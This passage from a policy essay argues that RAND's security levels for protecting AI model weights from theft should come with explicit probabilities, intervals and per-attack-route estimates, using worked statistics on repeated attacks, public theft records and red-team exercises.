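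|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 89% | Nearly 100% | 20% |
| 90% | 10% | 65% | Nearly 100% | 10% |
| 99% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 1% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |

Every row fits "can likely thwart" because the phrase sets no upper limit on the probability. To keep the chance of theft below 10% over ten independent operations, a system has to stop about 99% of them, which is much more than most people mean by "likely".

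"Likely" could also describe either how often operations fail or how confident the assessor is that the system is sound. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system has no flaw an OC4 operation could use, and thinks every operation would succeed if it has one. The chance of theft is then 10% after one operation and still 10% after a hundred. Real systems fall somewhere between this case and one where each attempt is independent. If there is a forgotten copy of the weights, many attackers could find it, while attempts to trick employees are closer to independent. RAND's wording for SL2 and SL4, "can likely thwart most", may combine both meanings, with "most" for the share of operations that fail and "likely" for the confidence.

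Repeated attempts matter less at SL5, because RAND expects only a handful of OC5 operations in total, and a single company might face one or none. Each operation can last for years, so the time period a probability covers matters more than the number of attempts. A probability for the first six months would cover only part of one operation.

### What SL5 promises

The wording for SL5 varies more than for the other levels. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, lead author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes a US government programme to make SL5 possible. The Institute for Security and Technology's web page about the task force behind the draft standard, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, uses its own wording for the goal.

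| Source | Wording |
|---|---|
| RAND, formal definition | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" |
| RAND, introducing the levels | "protected from top-priority operations" |
| Nevo | "help protect AI systems from the most capable adversaries" |
| Thiergart and colleagues | "could plausibly thwart top-priority operations" |
| Institute for Security and Technology | "capable of withstanding operations from the most capable nation-state actors" |

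RAND's formal definition is the weakest of these, because a claim can be plausible and still probably false. The task force's web page has no hedge. A policymaker who read only that page would expect much more from SL5 than RAND promises.

One participant in an online forum discussion about AI research took SL5 to mean roughly an 80–90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights within two years. If the effort continued with the same risk each year, the chance of theft over five years would be 23–43%.

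Another participant, who had worked in formal security, replied that nobody would get 80% protection for two years against such an effort. He thought that RAND's measures did not cover standard spying techniques and that companies would never accept the isolation the measures require. The two disagreed partly because they had different attackers in mind. He had taken "top priority" to mean as important to a state as its own survival, while the first participant meant one of the three most important cyberattacks of the year. After they cleared this up, he still thought two years was unrealistic for a file in regular use.

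Neither offered evidence for his figure, so we learn little from the exchange about how secure an SL5 system would be. But the numbers were still useful, because with the attacker, percentage and period specified, the two could tell a misunderstanding from a real disagreement.

### Estimating the chance of theft

The obvious place to look for evidence is the record of past thefts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025. (The one or two known leaks that RAND counts were models that got out, which isn't the same as a break-in.) How reassuring this is depends on how many thefts become public. Suppose ten companies had been worth robbing for three years each, which makes 30 company-years:

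| True chance of theft per company per year | Chance of no public theft, if every theft becomes public | Chance of no public theft, if one in ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 86% |
| 10% | 4% | 74% |
| 20% | 0.1% | 55% |
| 30% | Almost zero | 40% |

The absence of known thefts would be good evidence against a yearly rate of 10% or more if every theft became known. If only one in ten did, it would be unsurprising even at a yearly rate of 20%. The second case is more realistic for states because, according to RAND's experts, most of their attacks stay secret.

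*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) models part of a theft. It calculates the chance of success from the number of days the theft takes and an assumed, fixed daily chance of detection. The result doesn't include the chance that someone attempts a theft or reaches the weights. The 2025 proposal for quantitative AI risk modelling, mentioned earlier, concerns how much AI helps attackers, which would be one input to an estimate of the overall chance of theft.

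Exercises could supply some of the missing figures. Nevo proposes that US intelligence and military cyber agencies attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using unknown software flaws, physical intrusion, social engineering and insider credentials. The aim is to find and fix weaknesses, but the results would also show how often defenses succeeded or failed against a realistic attacker.

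That record would grow slowly. A system that the teams could beat half the time would still survive all four exercises in a year 6% of the time. Before a run of failed attacks became convincing, with less than a 5% chance of arising by luck, it would take:

- 14 exercises to rule out a 20% success rate, or three and a half years
- 29 exercises to rule out a 10% rate, or just over seven years
- 299 exercises to rule out a 1% rate, or about 75 years

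Pooling several companies would speed this up, but their systems differ. Nevo also wants companies to fix critical findings quickly, so the early results would apply to systems that have since changed. Exercises could therefore test a claim like "stops 80% of operations" within a few years, but not one like "stops 99%". The exercises would be more informative if the teams recorded each step, such as whether they got in, whether they reached the weights and how long the defenders took to notice.

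### The case for plain levels

Given how little data there is, it's reasonable to ask whether probabilities would add anything to security levels. Levels are already useful without them for comparing companies' commitments, which requires only a shared list of attackers. Nevo found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, a plan Google has since raised to SL2+. He also found that OpenAI had committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. The International AI Safety Report similarly distinguishes developers that commit to stopping syndicates and insiders from those that have made no public security commitments.

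Commitments to controls are also easier to check than commitments to probabilities. An inspector can find out whether a data centre limits outgoing data in hardware, but can't confirm that an attempted theft has an 8% chance of success. Even after a successful theft, the company could say it had been unlucky.

RAND's reasons for concrete benchmarks support this. RAND argues that one security team's idiosyncratic view could affect people far outside the company, and that policymakers need to be able to discuss a company's measures with it. Frameworks for a narrow type of system can also be more specific, because the systems have more in common. But RAND says it wants a shared understanding of how security measures "translate into actual security". A list of controls describes the measures, while "likely" only vaguely describes how much security they provide.

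Expert disagreement is the strongest reason not to publish a single number. In RAND's interviews, experts disagreed most about OC4 and OC5. Suppose half of a panel put the chance that an OC5 operation beats the SL5 controls at 5% and the other half put it at 95%. The average is 50%, which nobody on the panel believes. However, publishing only the label "SL5" would hide the same split. Disagreement is therefore a reason to publish the range of estimates rather than only the level.

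### Levels with numbers beside them

The smallest change would be to define "likely". The lowest band of RAND's feasibility scores already means up to a 20% chance of success, so a system could count as SL4 if the most capable OC4 operation had at most a 20% chance of stealing the weights. Companies would know what they were claiming, and the number could appear beside the word each time, which worked better than a separate table in the experiments on probability words. Ten independent operations with a 20% chance each would still have an 89% chance of at least one theft, so the definition would also have to state the number of operations or set a stricter threshold.

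A level could also come with an interval from an outside assessor. Here are two imaginary SL4 systems:

| System | Chance of stopping one OC4 operation | Chance of theft after three operations |
|---|---|---|
| K | 70–95% | 14–66% |
| L | 85–90% | 27–39% |

K might be better than L, but it might also be much worse. A government worried about a catastrophic theft would probably prefer L, but it couldn't tell them apart if both were simply rated "SL4". Wide intervals like K's would probably be common at first, but they would still be useful for identifying where a test or an inspection could reduce uncertainty the most. Assessors could also forecast the results of the exercises Nevo proposes, and the accuracy of their forecasts would show whose intervals are reliable.

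### Separate statements for each attack route

A single probability range for a whole system combines attack routes that experts largely agree about, such as ordinary hacking, with ones they dispute, such as physical break-ins. An assessor who rated each route separately could give a narrow range for hacking and a wide one for break-ins. Even some individual defences would need wide ranges. RAND reports a "heated debate" over limiting the rate of outgoing data, which some experts considered extremely useful and others ineffective.

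Separate figures would also show a company where to spend. The percentages below are invented, and each is the chance that one route gets a thief all the way to the weights:

| Route | Now | After halving the insider risk | After ending the break-in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking over the network | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Insider | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Supply chain | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Physical break-in | 2% | 2% | 0% |
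| Thief knows and uses the best route | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Thief tries all four independently | 33% | 25% | 32% |

Reducing the insider risk helps against both kinds of thief, while eliminating the break-in risk barely helps against either. The bottom rows are simplifications, because real operations combine routes. For example, a hacker might use a password handed over by a bribed employee. RAND says that scoring attacks one at a time misses these combinations, so someone would have to estimate them as well.

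Publishing the route-by-route estimates would show thieves which route to take. RAND accepts that companies have security information they can't responsibly share with outsiders. A company could give the estimates to a regulator or auditor in confidence and publish only the level, the overall interval, and the number of operations and period that the interval covers.
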